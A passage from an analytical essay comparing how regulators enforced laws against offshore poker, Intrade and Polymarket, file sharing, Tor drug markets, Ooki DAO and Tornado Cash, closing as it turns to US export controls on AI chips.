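2. Trade. The customer orders 100 "Yes" shares at 40 cents each. Polymarket's servers find somebody who will buy 100 "No" shares at 60 cents. The smart contract collects $40 from one and $60 from the other and issues the shares. Either person can sell their shares before the election.
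3. Report. A program cannot read the news, so after the election somebody puts down a deposit, typically $750, and proposes an answer. The answer stands if nobody challenges it within two hours. If the dispute continues, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on it.
4. Payout. The smart contract pays $1 for each winning share. The customer gets $100 or nothing.

No bank handles the bet and Polymarket never holds the stakes, unlike Intrade. But several groups of people can still interfere:

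- Whoever runs the website can refuse customers or take a market down.
- The developers wrote the smart contract, and may have kept a key that lets them change or pause it.
- Circle can freeze the USDC at any address.
- The people who report outcomes decide who wins. In March 2025 one holder of UMA cast about a quarter of the votes in a dispute over whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States. The market, worth about $7 million, paid out on "Yes" although there was no deal, and Polymarket refused to give refunds.
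- Validators, the computers that add new transactions to the blockchain, can leave a transaction out.

### Augur and Polymarket

Augur was an attempt to build a betting market with nobody in charge. Its founders began work in 2014 and released it in July 2018 on Ethereum, the main blockchain for smart contracts. Users ran the program on their own computers, so there was no central website to block. They bet in ether, Ethereum's own currency, which no company can freeze. Holders of a token called REP reported the outcomes, and lost tokens if they backed an answer that the others rejected. The foundation that funded development could halt the contracts in an emergency, but it gave up that power within weeks of the launch.

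Anyone could open a market on anything. Users soon opened markets on whether Donald Trump and other public figures would die by a certain date, and nobody could remove those markets.

| | Augur at its launch in 2018 | Polymarket's international site |
|---|---|---|
| Website | None needed | Run by the company |
| Who creates markets | Anyone | The company |
| Who matches trades | Smart contracts | The company's servers |
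| Currency | Ether | USDC |
| Who reports outcomes | REP holders | Anyone approved to propose an answer, then UMA holders |
| Who can halt trading | Nobody, once the foundation gave up its switch | The company |

Polymarket used the last of these powers in October 2026, when it temporarily stopped trading on its international platform after a security problem at an outside supplier, according to ABC News' *Polymarket paused international trading after security issue* (2026).

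Augur had 265 users the day after its launch and 37 a month later. Sacra's investor research report *Polymarket vs Kalshi* attributes the decline to designs that required users to run their own Ethereum node, a computer that keeps a copy of the whole ledger. It attributes Polymarket's growth to an easier website, markets selected by the company, and quick trades in USDC. Each of these features also gave regulators a person or company to pursue.

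The comparison is imperfect because Polymarket arrived two years later, when more people owned cryptocurrency, and the pandemic and then the 2024 presidential election helped it attract bettors. Augur switched to a dollar-linked token in 2020 and still didn't recover, although Ethereum's transaction fees were high that year. Even so, bettors have the same reason as poker players to go where the others are, and a hard-to-use market will struggle to attract its first few thousand.

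The CFTC, which had sued Intrade, never acted against Augur. But in October 2018 one of its commissioners, Brian Quintenz, suggested that a smart contract's developers might be liable if they could foresee that Americans would probably use it to break the commission's rules.

### Polymarket's settlement, exile and licence

In January 2022 the CFTC found that Polymarket had offered more than 900 markets without registering as an exchange. Smart contracts held the stakes, but this did not protect the company, because it had created the markets, displayed them on its site and arranged how they would settle. Polymarket paid $1.4 million, closed its American business and began blocking American internet addresses.

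Polymarket then moved its legal home to Panama. NPR (2026) visited the address and found a law office where a worker had never heard of Polymarket. At least 15 other cryptocurrency companies used the same office. Panamanian courts presume that foreign judgments are invalid unless the country's supreme court approves them, so the address helps protect the company's assets from lawsuits. It did less to protect Coplan, who still lived in Manhattan. In November 2024, FBI agents broke down his apartment door with a battering ram while investigating whether Polymarket was still serving Americans.

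The Justice Department dropped that investigation within months of President Trump's second inauguration. The president's son Donald Trump Jr. became an adviser to Polymarket, and his venture capital firm invested in it. In July 2025 Polymarket bought QCEX, a small exchange that already had a CFTC licence, for $112 million. That December it opened a waiting list for American customers, starting with sports, according to Fortune's *Polymarket announces return to the U.S* (2025).

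The result is two services. Associated Press' *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026) describes them as similar for customers. Polymarket US takes ordinary dollars, is regulated by the CFTC and offers far fewer contracts. The international site still runs on a blockchain, takes cryptocurrency and offers bets on wars and military strikes, which American law forbids. The company says it keeps the two apart.

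The CFTC was more lenient than the regulators who had refused PokerStars a licence. It licensed Polymarket while the company's international site was still taking billions of dollars from people who were probably American. A change of government seems to explain this better than the technology does. Washington could reverse that leniency, and Bruce Zagaris, a lawyer NPR interviewed, warned that offshore platforms might have trouble with the next administration.

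### How many Americans got past the block

An American who opens Polymarket's international site can see the prices but not trade. A VPN gets around this for a few dollars a month, though Polymarket's terms forbid using one. Timothy Massad, a former chairman of the CFTC, told NPR that the company could do more to block Americans. Some betting sites, for example, check a phone's GPS position, which a VPN does not change.

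The main estimate of how many Americans get through comes from Harry Crane, a statistician at Rutgers University. Crane & Zeng Consulting published it in June 2026 for the Coalition for Prediction Markets, a lobbying group whose members include Kalshi, Coinbase and Crypto.com. Kalshi is the largest licensed prediction market in the United States and competes directly with Polymarket, which is not a member. Crane kept editorial control, according to *Americans Are Trading Billions of Dollars on Polymarket’s Banned Offshore Platform* (2026), a Wired article.

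The study covered May 2025 to April 2026. Since nobody outside the company can see where traders are, Crane inferred it from two patterns: which sports people bet on and at what hours they traded. The principle is easiest to see with one pattern and invented numbers. Suppose Americans place 80% of their sports bets on American leagues and everyone else places 20%. If 50% of the bets on a site are on American leagues, half of its sports betting is American, because

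American share = (site's figure − foreigners' figure) ÷ (Americans' figure − foreigners' figure) = (50 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20)

If foreigners place 35% of their bets on American leagues, the American share of the same site is only a third. This estimate depends heavily on assumptions about foreign bettors, and American basketball has many fans abroad.

Crane's central estimate attributed about 30% of Polymarket's $55.6 billion volume, or nearly $17 billion, to Americans. The estimates ranged from $10.6 billion to $26.7 billion, or about a fifth to almost half. For sports, the estimated American share was roughly half. Charles Martineau, a finance scholar at the University of Toronto who was not involved in the study, called the method imperfect but the estimate reasonable.

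The range of $11 billion to $34 billion covers five offshore markets together, though some reports, including Chepkova (2026), in *The CFTC’s New Rulebook Doesn’t Reach a $34 Billion Offshore Prediction Market*, give it for Polymarket alone. BeInCrypto's *US Traders Fuel 25% of Tracked Offshore Prediction Market Volume* lists the five as Polymarket, Opinion, Predict, Limitless and Myriad, and gives a central estimate of $21.2 billion for all of them.

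The coalition's members benefit from a high estimate. On 30 April 2026 Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara wrote to the CFTC that tighter rules for licensed exchanges would push customers offshore, and in June Crane's study provided a number to support that argument. Trading volume also overstates how much money people put at risk. Researchers at Columbia University estimated in 2025 that about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over three years came from wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or with partners to make a market look busier.

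Allium, a company that sells blockchain data, came to a similar conclusion. Denk and Shehdula, in *US-linked wallets are the biggest political crowd on Polymarket despite being geoblocked*, assigned wallets to countries by their activity on the blockchain rather than by internet address. Allium estimated that Americans bet about $571 million on politics over a year. Hong Kong came second with $422 million, according to a CoinDesk story reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange LCX.

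Allium's figure is far below Crane's because it covers only political markets and only the roughly 6% of traders that Allium could link to a country. It shows that many Americans got past the block, but not what share of all traders they were, since the wallets that are easiest to link to a country may not be typical. The Americans were no better than others at picking winners, so Denk and Shehdula think most were speculating, though they don't rule out insider trading.

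A bank or broker would know its customers' names and addresses and could refuse Americans even if the website's block failed. Trading from a wallet involves no bank or broker, so a VPN alone may be enough to get access. In Tim Wu's terms, the customer pays a few dollars to reduce a small risk to almost nothing. The CFTC has not said it would pursue people whose only offence was using a VPN.

In April 2026 prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, a US Army master sergeant, with using a VPN in North Carolina to bet $33,000 on Polymarket that the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro would fall. They say Van Dyke helped plan the operation that captured Maduro and won more than $400,000 from the bet. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, said the company had cooperated with the investigation. So Polymarket could help prosecutors find one American suspected of a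 serious crime, even though its block had let that person in.

Neither estimate measures how much use the geoblock prevented. Nobody knows how many Americans gave up when they saw the blocked page, or how many would have joined the international site without the block.

### The licensed market overtakes

Americans now have legal alternatives, which have grown faster than offshore markets. Traders Union's *U.S. offshore prediction market activity reaches up to $34 billion, report says* repeats Crane's figures, which show the offshore share of all the trading the study tracked falling from 84.4% in 2024 to 60.9% in 2025. In the year to April 2026, offshore markets handled $93.9 billion and CFTC-regulated markets $74 billion, an offshore share of 56%.

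Those totals include foreign customers. If everyone on the licensed exchanges was American, then by Crane's central estimate Americans did a little over a fifth of their trading offshore. By July 2026, Kalshi had about two-thirds of the combined volume of Kalshi and Polymarket. The Associated Press put that combined volume at $26.6 billion, apparently for one month.

Polymarket's own licensed exchange handled about $1.6 billion in April 2026, while the international site handled around $9 billion. Pew Research Center therefore treats the international site as the main one.

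Chepkova concludes that licensed access draws users away from offshore markets. This is plausible and fits the behavior of French and Spanish poker players, who mostly stayed with sites licensed at home. But offshore volume grew 179% between 2024 and 2025. Many of Kalshi's customers may be new to prediction markets, or may have moved from licensed bookmakers, since much of its business is sports betting. So a fall in the offshore share doesn't show how many people left offshore sites.

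### The CFTC against the states

Several American states treat sports contracts on prediction markets as unlicensed gambling, and courts in some of them have ordered exchanges to block local customers. The CFTC, which considers itself the only regulator of these markets, objects to these blocks. The dispute is about licensed exchanges blocking customers by state, and does not affect the block on Americans at Polymarket's international site.

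On 5 November 2026 the CFTC published its interpretation of a rule that requires exchanges to give customers impartial access. Halvorsen (2026) reported in *CFTC impartial-access order lands in state-ban fight* that exchanges and the brokers they work with had 30 days either to end restrictions by state or to explain why they could not. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, said that derivatives markets must work the same way across the country.

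*CFTC Tells Prediction Exchanges to End State Geofencing* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the interpretation does not mention state courts. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission on a collision course with courts* (2026) names New York, Michigan and Connecticut among the states with conflicting orders. It quotes a critic at Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, who thinks the CFTC is telling companies to defy judges.

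The first test came in Utah, which the CFTC had sued on 28 October to stop it from enforcing its ban. Utah had filed 14 criminal charges against Kalshi, and after losing in court the company began blocking customers in the state on 23 November (Winslow, 2026, *Kalshi blocks Utah users from its markets after court ruling*). Utah then moved to drop the charges but kept the option to refile them (ReadWrite, 2026, *Kalshi exits Utah as state moves to drop 14 criminal charges*). Days after Kalshi withdrew, Polymarket stopped people in Utah from betting on several categories in its app (KSL, *Polymarket places restrictions on Utah users*).

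Kalshi therefore obeyed a state's criminal law two and a half weeks after its federal regulator told it not to block customers by state. A licensed exchange also knows its customers' identities and bank accounts, which should make its block much harder to evade than one based on internet addresses alone. Nobody has published a measurement of this.

### Ooki DAO: suing the token holders

Polymarket kept a company that the CFTC could fine, but Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner tried to get rid of theirs. Their firm, bZeroX, had built a program that let people borrow cryptocurrency to make larger bets on its price. In August 2021 they transferred control of the program to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members hold tokens and vote on how to change a program or spend its funds. Kistner told the community that regulators would find nothing to act on because "we've given it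 all to the community". The group later took the name Ooki DAO.

In September 2022 the CFTC fined Bean, Kistner and bZeroX $250,000 for running an unregistered trading business, and sued the DAO for continuing to run it. The CFTC had no address for the DAO, so it delivered the lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and announced it in the online forum.

Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, dissented because the agency counted anyone who had voted with their tokens as a member. Under that rule, a person who had voted for better compliance would be liable, while a large investor who had never voted would not. Several cryptocurrency groups made similar objections in court.

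Judge William Orrick in San Francisco ruled in December 2022 that the DAO was an unincorporated association under California law, meaning a group of people acting together for a common purpose, and that the CFTC could sue it. He also had the CFTC serve the lawsuit on Bean and Kistner, who had held tokens. Nobody appeared for the DAO, and in June 2023 Orrick gave the CFTC a default judgment. He ordered the DAO to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and required its website to shut down.

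The judgment established that giving control to token holders does not put a service beyond the law. It is less clear from the judgment who has to pay, because nobody defended the DAO and so no court heard a full argument about which token holders belonged to it. In a second case, people who had lost money when a hacker stole about $55 million from the same program in 2021 sued its token holders for negligence. In March 2023 another California judge let the claim proceed on the theory that the holders were partners in a general partnership, which would make each of them personally responsible for its debts.

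Some DAOs have responded by forming legal entities. Wyoming has allowed them to register as limited liability companies since 2021. Registration protects members from personal liability, but the company must have an agent in the state who can receive lawsuits. This restores one of the points of control that the founders of bZeroX had wanted to remove.

### Tornado Cash: sanctions against a program

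The token holders of Ooki DAO could still vote to change their program. Tornado Cash, which mixes cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, tests what happens when nobody can. It works like this:

1. A user generates a secret number, computes a code from it, and deposits a fixed amount, such as 10 ether, into a smart contract along with the code.
2. The contract pools the deposit with others of the same size.
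3. Later, from a new address, the user submits a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of mathematics that proves the user knows the secret behind one of the deposits without revealing which one.
4. The contract pays 10 ether to the new address and records a marker that prevents a second withdrawal of the same deposit.

Anyone can see the deposits and withdrawals, but observers cannot match them to each other. The pool hides these links better as more people use it, just as Tor hides its users better when it has more of them. In May 2020 the three developers, Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev, gave up the ability to change or stop the pools. They still had a website, and holders of a separate token could vote on the rest of the project.

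On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The $7 billion was close to all the money that had ever passed through the service, and blockchain analysts estimated that the criminal share was much lower.

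Circle immediately froze the USDC at the listed addresses. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, removed the project, and companies that connect wallets to Ethereum refused to pass on requests to Tornado Cash. By November, more than 70% of new Ethereum blocks, the batches in which validators add transactions, came through services that left out payments involving the listed addresses. Tornado Cash still worked, usually after a short delay, because only one willing validator is needed to include a payment. As a prank, an anonymous user sent small sums through it to celebrities, who could not refuse the money and so had technically dealt with a sanctioned service.

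Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that money flowing into Tornado Cash fell by 68% in the thirty days after the sanctions. The North Korean hackers moved to other mixers, including one called Sinbad. Police seized Sinbad in November 2023, and by the following March the hackers were using Tornado Cash again. The sanctions probably drove away mostly law-abiding users, who had reason to fear the Treasury, and affected thieves mainly by shrinking the crowd that helped hide them.

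Six users sued, with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law of 1977 lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. The court held that property is something a person can own, and that nobody owned the unchangeable pools because nobody could stop others from using them. For similar reasons, it rejected the Treasury's arguments that the pools were contracts or services. The judges recognised the danger of money laundering but left it to Congress to update the law.

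The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. The ruling is narrower than many of its supporters suggested. It interprets one statute and does not establish a constitutional right to publish such software, and it applies only to smart contracts that nobody can change. If the developers had kept a key that let them change the contracts, the Treasury could have argued that the pools were the developers' property.

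### The developers on trial

Governments can prosecute a program's developers even when they cannot control the program. Dutch police arrested Pertsev two days after the sanctions. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced him to five years and four months for money laundering, and he appealed. The judges did not accept that the developers' inability to stop criminals excused them, because the developers had designed the service that way. This inability, which saved the pools from American sanctions, thus counted against Pertsev in the Netherlands.

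American agents arrested Storm in August 2023. Prosecutors accused Storm of conspiring to launder money, to break sanctions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. They emphasised that Storm had controlled the website, decided what to build next and had a share of the profits through tokens. The defence argued that Storm had never held a customer's money and could not have stopped a withdrawal.

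An important question in the case was whether a person must control money to "transmit" it. In 2019 the Treasury's financial crime office said that supplying software for anonymous payments does not make someone a money transmitter. Prosecutors relied on a different part of the statute, which covers sending money that the defendant knows comes from crime. Judge Katherine Polk Failla ruled before the trial that the law did not require control.

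On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed business, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two charges. Two weeks later a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent was not a crime, and that the department would not bring new charges of this kind where software is truly decentralised and never holds users' money. A later administration can reverse this policy.

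Two other developers, Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, had a weaker defense because their bitcoin mixer, Samourai Wallet, depended on a server they operated. Both pleaded guilty in July 2025, and a judge sentenced them to five and four years in prison, respectively.

These cases leave blockchain developers more exposed to liability than file-sharing developers. Knowing about infringement was not enough to make Cox liable, but under the money-transmission statute, knowing that the funds come from crime is part of the offence. A developer who has read news reports about stolen money in a mixer is therefore at greater legal risk than one who knows that people share films over BitTorrent, at least while the developer still runs some service around the program.

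Storm's retrial on the two remaining charges is due to start in April 2027. The jury will have to decide whether Storm, who kept running a website for pools that no one could stop, had agreed to help the thieves who used them.

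## What decided whether enforcement worked in the five cases

In all five cases the builders put something out of the regulators' reach, and the regulators found something else to act on. The results ranged from the collapse of American online poker to a nine-week dip in drug sales over Tor. The table lists the action with the largest measured effect in each case.

| Case | What the design removed | What stayed reachable | Most effective tool | Size of the effect | How long it lasted |
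|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore betting | The operator, and the checks that depend on its licence | Banks, advertisers, founders who travelled | Charges, frozen accounts and seized domain names against three poker sites, 2011 | American online poker down 97% by 2013, against 62% in Germany | At least two years, for poker only |
| Intrade | American jurisdiction over the company | The company, its accounts, a helpful Irish regulator | CFTC lawsuit, 2012 | All American customers shut out (up to 40% of the total in 2005) | Until the company closed, under four months later |
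| File sharing | The central server, and any payment | Search sites, file stores, internet providers, users | Swedish law exposing uploaders, 2009 | Internet traffic down 16%, music sales up 36% | About six months, except for digital music sales |
| Tor drug markets | The operator's name, the site's location, the banks | Operators' mistakes, some relays, the post | Operation Onymous, 2014 | Fewer than one in ten sellers from the closed markets reappeared on the two still open | Sales recovered after about nine weeks |
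| Blockchain markets and mixers | The company holding the money, the banks | Websites, developers, the issuer of USDC | US sanctions on Tornado Cash, 2022 | Incoming money down 68% in thirty days | North Korean hackers were back by March 2024 |

The effects are measured in different units, so nobody can rank them exactly. Polymarket's geoblock is left out of the comparison because no study has measured how many Americans it kept out. Still, the most lasting results came in the two cases where a known company held its customers' money.

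### Getting around a law instead of changing it

People who dislike a law can try to change it or try to avoid it. Wu compared the two with another calculation about speeding. Suppose a state has 100,000 drivers who would each gain $50 from the repeal of the speed limit, and a campaign for repeal costs $100,000, or $1 per driver. Every driver would benefit from repeal whether or not they had paid, so most wait for someone else to pay and the campaign never starts. A driver who buys a radar detector benefits without having to organise anyone else.

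Like the drivers, music listeners had little influence on the law they were expected to follow. Industry groups spent 21 years negotiating the American copyright statute of 1976 among themselves. About two decades later, Napster gave listeners a way to evade it.

Wu argued that software could defeat copyright because the law had two weaknesses. The first was its dependence on gatekeepers, people or firms whose specialised services an offender cannot do without, such as doctors for prescription drugs. Copyright's gatekeepers were publishers and record manufacturers, and copyright owners almost never sued anyone for copying at home before the 1990s. Gatekeepers are useful only while their services stay specialised, and home computers and the internet let anyone copy and distribute music. The second weakness was that most downloaders saw nothing wrong with downloading. In a survey from 2000,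 78% of them did not think of it as stealing. Wu expected few other laws to have weaknesses like these, so he thought using software to defeat laws would be of limited use elsewhere.

Wu built this theory on file sharing, so file sharing cannot test it. Later events do support part of the theory. Wu doubted that Grokster's early victory in court would survive on appeal, and in 2005 the Supreme Court ruled against the company. Offshore poker also fits the theory, because moving large sums in dollars remained a specialised service and pressure on banks kept hurting the poker companies.

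But people used software to avoid regulation in more areas than Wu expected. Financial regulation also relies on gatekeepers, mainly banks, brokers and exchanges that check their customers, and smart contracts let people bet without them. Many Americans probably also see betting on an election as harmless. Polymarket therefore had both advantages that Wu thought were unique to file sharing.

### Control through companies at home

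*The Internet and the Abiding Significance of Territorial Sovereignty* (Goldsmith, 1998) argued that governments could still enforce national laws, at a time when many writers thought the internet had made them unenforceable. Goldsmith accepted that a government can rarely punish someone abroad who has no property or presence in its territory. But it can punish its own residents for using a foreign service, and regulate the local companies that carry the traffic and the equipment that receives it. These measures make the service more expensive or awkward to reach, and regulation "need not be perfect to be effective".

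*Who Controls the Internet?* (Goldsmith and Wu, 2006) develops this argument through case studies. Kerr (2007) summarises nine of them in a review of the book, *Enforcing Law Online*. In one, a French judge ordered Yahoo in 2000 to stop people in France from reaching auctions of Nazi goods on its American site. Yahoo replied that it could not block French users alone, but it had assets in France that the court could seize, and it took the auctions down.

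Another case is Sealand, an abandoned concrete tower in the North Sea six miles from Britain. In 1999 its occupants tried to turn it into a data haven, where companies could keep their computers beyond any government's control. The attempt failed partly because other businesses would not cooperate with companies based there.

Antigua's bookmakers had the same problem as Sealand's customers. Their government could protect them at home, but they still needed American banks and advertisers. Of the five cases, offshore poker best supports the theory, though enforcement took more than pressure on intermediaries. For almost five years after the 2006 payments law, the poker companies kept finding new ways to disguise deposits. They left the American market only when prosecutors charged their founders and seized their domain names and accounts.

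File sharing and Tor are harder for the theory to explain. BitTorrent users pay nobody, and drug buyers on Tor pay in cryptocurrency, so there is no bank for a government to pressure. A government can still act through internet providers, but only if its law gives them duties. British courts order providers to block sites. In the Cox case, the American Supreme Court declined to hold a provider liable merely for serving customers it knew were infringing copyright.

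Kerr thought the book's argument was right as far as it went but that its authors had picked their examples carefully. Many of them involve large companies, which are easy to find and have money to lose. He offered nine examples that pointed the other way, including these three:

- The US government charged only about a hundred people a year with computer hacking.
- About two-thirds of all email was spam.
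- Online gambling sites took about $6 billion from Americans, although every state banned them.

Within six years of Kerr's gambling example, most of the American poker business had gone. Kerr had allowed for such changes. He thought enforcement could be judged only for the near term, because the law, the technology and regulators' methods all keep changing.

He proposed judging a law's chances of success by whom it regulates, how much compliance it needs, which side is ahead technically at the time, and whether the necessary measures are affordable and politically acceptable. Companies are easier to regulate than individuals, and ordinary people are easier to regulate than determined offenders.

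Movius (2007), another reviewer, objected that Goldsmith and Wu paid too little attention to people who get around controls. She also pointed out that Yahoo had removed the goods for everyone, including Americans who could lawfully buy them, instead of using technology to block only French users. Similarly, after a lawsuit about commodities and economic figures, Intrade closed all its markets to Americans, including those on elections and film awards. A company under threat may give up more than the regulator asked for, which makes enforcement look more precise than it is.

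### Whether enforcement makes services decentralise

Copyright owners sued one central company after another, and each new generation of programs had less at the centre to sue. Seltzer concluded in *Infrastructures of Censorship and Lessons from Copyright Resistance* that legal threats cause this change, because large, central services attract lawsuits and the advantage passes to smaller ones that "trade mass reach for persistence". Enforcers then have to widen their search. Record companies filed complaints against more than 30,000 people, and copyright owners later turned to search engines, hosting companies and domain names.

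The wider search also hit the wrong targets. Some of the early lawsuits named people who were dead or had no computer, and researchers at the University of Washington received infringement notices addressed to a laser printer. American officials seized a domain name of Rojadirecta, a sports linking site that had been cleared of infringement in Spain. Seltzer judged that enforcement often fails to stop copying but still burdens everyone who runs or uses the network.

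Other services decentralized, as file sharing had. The founders of bZeroX handed control of their program to token holders, hoping to leave regulators with nothing to act on. Intrade had held its customers' money in its own accounts, while Polymarket put customers' stakes on a blockchain.

But enforcement did not always push services to decentralise. The large poker companies did not do so after 2011. Even after police had closed several drug markets on Tor, the biggest ones still had administrators who could run off with the money. By 2011 most Germans who watched unlicensed films and series had gone back to central streaming and file-hosting sites.

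*Resistant protocols* argues that decentralisation makes a service worse, so successful developers use only as much of it as the law forces on them. BitTorrent in 2005 was in many ways more centralised than Kazaa had been, because it left searching to ordinary websites. The essay claims more broadly that the most popular file-sharing programs were never the most decentralised.

Gnutella, a file-sharing protocol released in March 2000, shows the drawbacks of decentralisation. Wu described its early version as almost completely decentralised, with every computer doing the same job. That July, Napster users who feared a court-ordered closure rushed to Gnutella, and the network was unusable for more than a month. Nearly 70% of its users shared no files, and the most active 1% of computers answered almost half of all searches. Later versions gave more work to faster computers, as Kazaa did. Even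 so, by July 2002 Gnutella had about 160,000 computers online on average, while Kazaa's network had two to four million users. Nobody had sued Gnutella's developers by 2003, but most file-sharers were using other networks.

Augur and Polymarket are a second example of the same trade-off. Polymarket reintroduced a company, a website and a dollar-linked currency, and attracted far more customers than Augur. Tor does not fit, because its designers wanted confidential communication and were not trying to escape a lawsuit. Tornado Cash is a doubtful case, because its developers gave up control of the pools two years before the sanctions but may have been preparing for something like them.

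People can tell only afterwards whether a design had "just enough" decentralisation. Kazaa's seemed sufficient until 2005, when the Supreme Court ruled that a company could be liable for encouraging copying. Someone must also run any parts that remain centralised. Pirate Bay's operators went to prison, and police have come to the homes of a few Tor volunteers. A service that depends on people willing to take such risks can fail when they tire of taking them, even if the software stays the same.

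### The conditions that mattered

Regulators' strongest hold on operators came from the operators' need for ordinary money. Banks could refuse payments, courts could freeze accounts, and the poker companies' attempts to hide deposits exposed them to fraud charges, which carried far longer sentences than the gambling offences. Cryptocurrency weakened this hold but did not quite end it, because Circle can freeze the coins it issues and most customers eventually want to change their winnings into dollars.

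A service that needs many users has to be easy to find, and regulators can find it too. Poker players want opponents, bettors want someone to take the other side, and Tor users want a crowd to hide in. Wu's account of file sharing does not apply here, because people who copied music could rely on everyone else to keep buying it, which paid for new songs. Poker players and Tor users need other people to join them, so frightening off the cautious majority also hurts those who stay.

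However, users can move to another site, as drug buyers did when they went to the next market. American poker players had nowhere comparable to go because prosecutors acted against the three largest sites on the same day. Similarly, in Britain, blocking one website produced no lasting increase in licensed viewing, but blocking 53 did.

Wu's condition for gatekeepers amounts to dependence on a scarce input. In the 1980s American prosecutors caught two Elvis Presley enthusiasts who were selling unauthorised records by the thousand. Their business needed records, catalogues and customers, all of which left a trail. MP3 files removed most of those needs. In the later cases, the scarce input was usually something people had built up over time, such as Megaupload's store of films or a drug seller's reputation. Police could destroy these, but others could build new ones. None of the five designs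 depended on equipment that only a few firms in the world could make, so these cases don't directly test how enforcement works against a service that does.

Most people stay on services that regulators can reach because the alternatives are slower or less convenient. Small obstacles deter casual users but have little effect on committed ones. Kerr noted that by 2007 commercial services could identify an internet user's country with up to 99% accuracy, but that determined users could defeat them fairly easily. Polymarket's American customers, who use VPNs, are among the committed users. A regulator who makes evasion slightly harder can therefore expect far fewer people to evade, but a much smaller drop in activity among those who care most.

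Cooperation between states depends on whether they agree that something is wrong. Goldsmith explained that extradition treaties normally require an act to be a crime in both countries. This requirement protected Antigua's bookmakers, who held licences there, and Onel de Guzman, who released the "Love Bug" virus from the Philippines in 2000. The virus did billions of dollars of damage, but the Philippines had no computer crime law, so nobody charged him.

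Police in many countries cooperate against drug markets and child abuse sites because nearly all governments condemn them. The drug markets still recovered, so cooperation alone is not enough. A friendly jurisdiction did not always protect companies either. Kazaa's parent company was registered in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law, and Grokster kept its servers in Nevis, but both lost in court elsewhere.

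A lawful alternative gives people somewhere to go when a service closes or becomes inconvenient to use. French and Spanish poker players mostly used sites licensed in their own countries, and some of the Brazilian pirate site's users moved to Netflix. According to Kerr, Goldsmith and Wu similarly argued that the lawsuits against music file sharing helped clear the way for iTunes. The comparisons between countries are rough, and an alternative is possible only where the government is willing to permit the activity. An alternative was also not essential, since American online poker collapsed before any state had opened a legal site.

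Whether enforcement worked seems to have depended most on whether the technology needed ordinary money and many users. Poker needed both, and the American exit from it was the largest effect of enforcement in the five cases. BitTorrent and Tor needed many users but no bank payments, and enforcement against them mostly had temporary or partial results. This is a judgement from only five cases, and other examples could change which factors seem most important.

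### The designs nobody remembers

The five cases are a poor sample because they are famous. Wu listed 58 file-sharing programs released between 1999 and 2002, of which only four or five had lasting importance. Someone who studies only Napster, Kazaa and BitTorrent will therefore overestimate how often such projects succeed. The list does not show that lawsuits defeat nine designs in ten, since several of the programs used the same network and many failed because they worked badly or attracted few users.

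Other omissions bias the record in the opposite direction. Court records leave out operators whom police never identified, and researchers may never study an illegal service that stays small. Kerr's nine counterexamples also show how easily an author can choose cases that favour regulators.

The five cases also leave out laws that nobody tried to defeat with software, which Wu thought were the great majority. The cases can show how particular designs and enforcement tools affect each other, but their success rate would not be a useful estimate of the chance that a future regulator will succeed.

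### Reducing an activity and preventing it

Whether enforcement has worked depends on what the law is for. Kerr compared copyright with Chinese censorship. Copyright can tolerate a lot of copying, because artists and studios need only enough sales to make their work worthwhile. Censorship fails if millions of people can read what the government wants to hide. Blocking half of all violations would therefore be a success for copyright but nearly useless for censorship.

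The most demanding laws aim to prevent even one occurrence. Suppose that several people independently try to do something forbidden, and that enforcement has the same chance of stopping each attempt. Then

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (chance of stopping one attempt)^(number of attempts)

If the authorities have a 90% chance of stopping each attempt and ten people try, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. To have a 95% chance of stopping all ten, they would need about a 99.5% chance of stopping each one. Deterrence helps by reducing the number of attempts. With five attempts instead of ten, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 41%.

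Real attempts are rarely independent. A method that works once can spread, as when programmers copied the Napster protocol, and one investigation can expose several offenders, as the Hansa investigation did. The simple formula can therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic, but the difference between the two aims remains large under any reasonable assumptions.

Average figures can also hide the most important failures. The sanctions on Tornado Cash sharply reduced the money coming in but did not stop the North Korean hackers. Polymarket's geoblock may have kept out many ordinary Americans, but prosecutors say a soldier with secret knowledge of a military operation got past it.

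Prevention becomes more realistic when a government accepts serious harm to everyone else. Kerr thought China achieved the most complete compliance by rebuilding the network around the censor's needs, but did extreme social and economic harm. Russia has at times gone further by shutting down mobile internet, which blocks lawful sites too.

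## What controls on AI chips and computing power have achieved so far

Training a frontier AI model depends on chips from a handful of suppliers, so since October 2022 the United States has tried to limit China's computing power through export controls on chips. Court cases and published estimates now show how people have got around these controls.

### Who makes an AI chip

A chip passes through several companies on its way to a data centre:

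1. Nvidia designs most AI chips. AMD is its main American competitor, and Google designs its own chip, the TPU, with Broadcom.
2. TSMC in Taiwan prints most of the designs onto silicon using ASML's machines. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the other equipment.
3. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor.
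4. TSMC and specialist packaging firms, such as ASE and Amkor, join the processor and memory into one unit.
5. Server makers, including Super Micro, Dell and Asus, build the chips into machines for cloud companies and other data centre owners.

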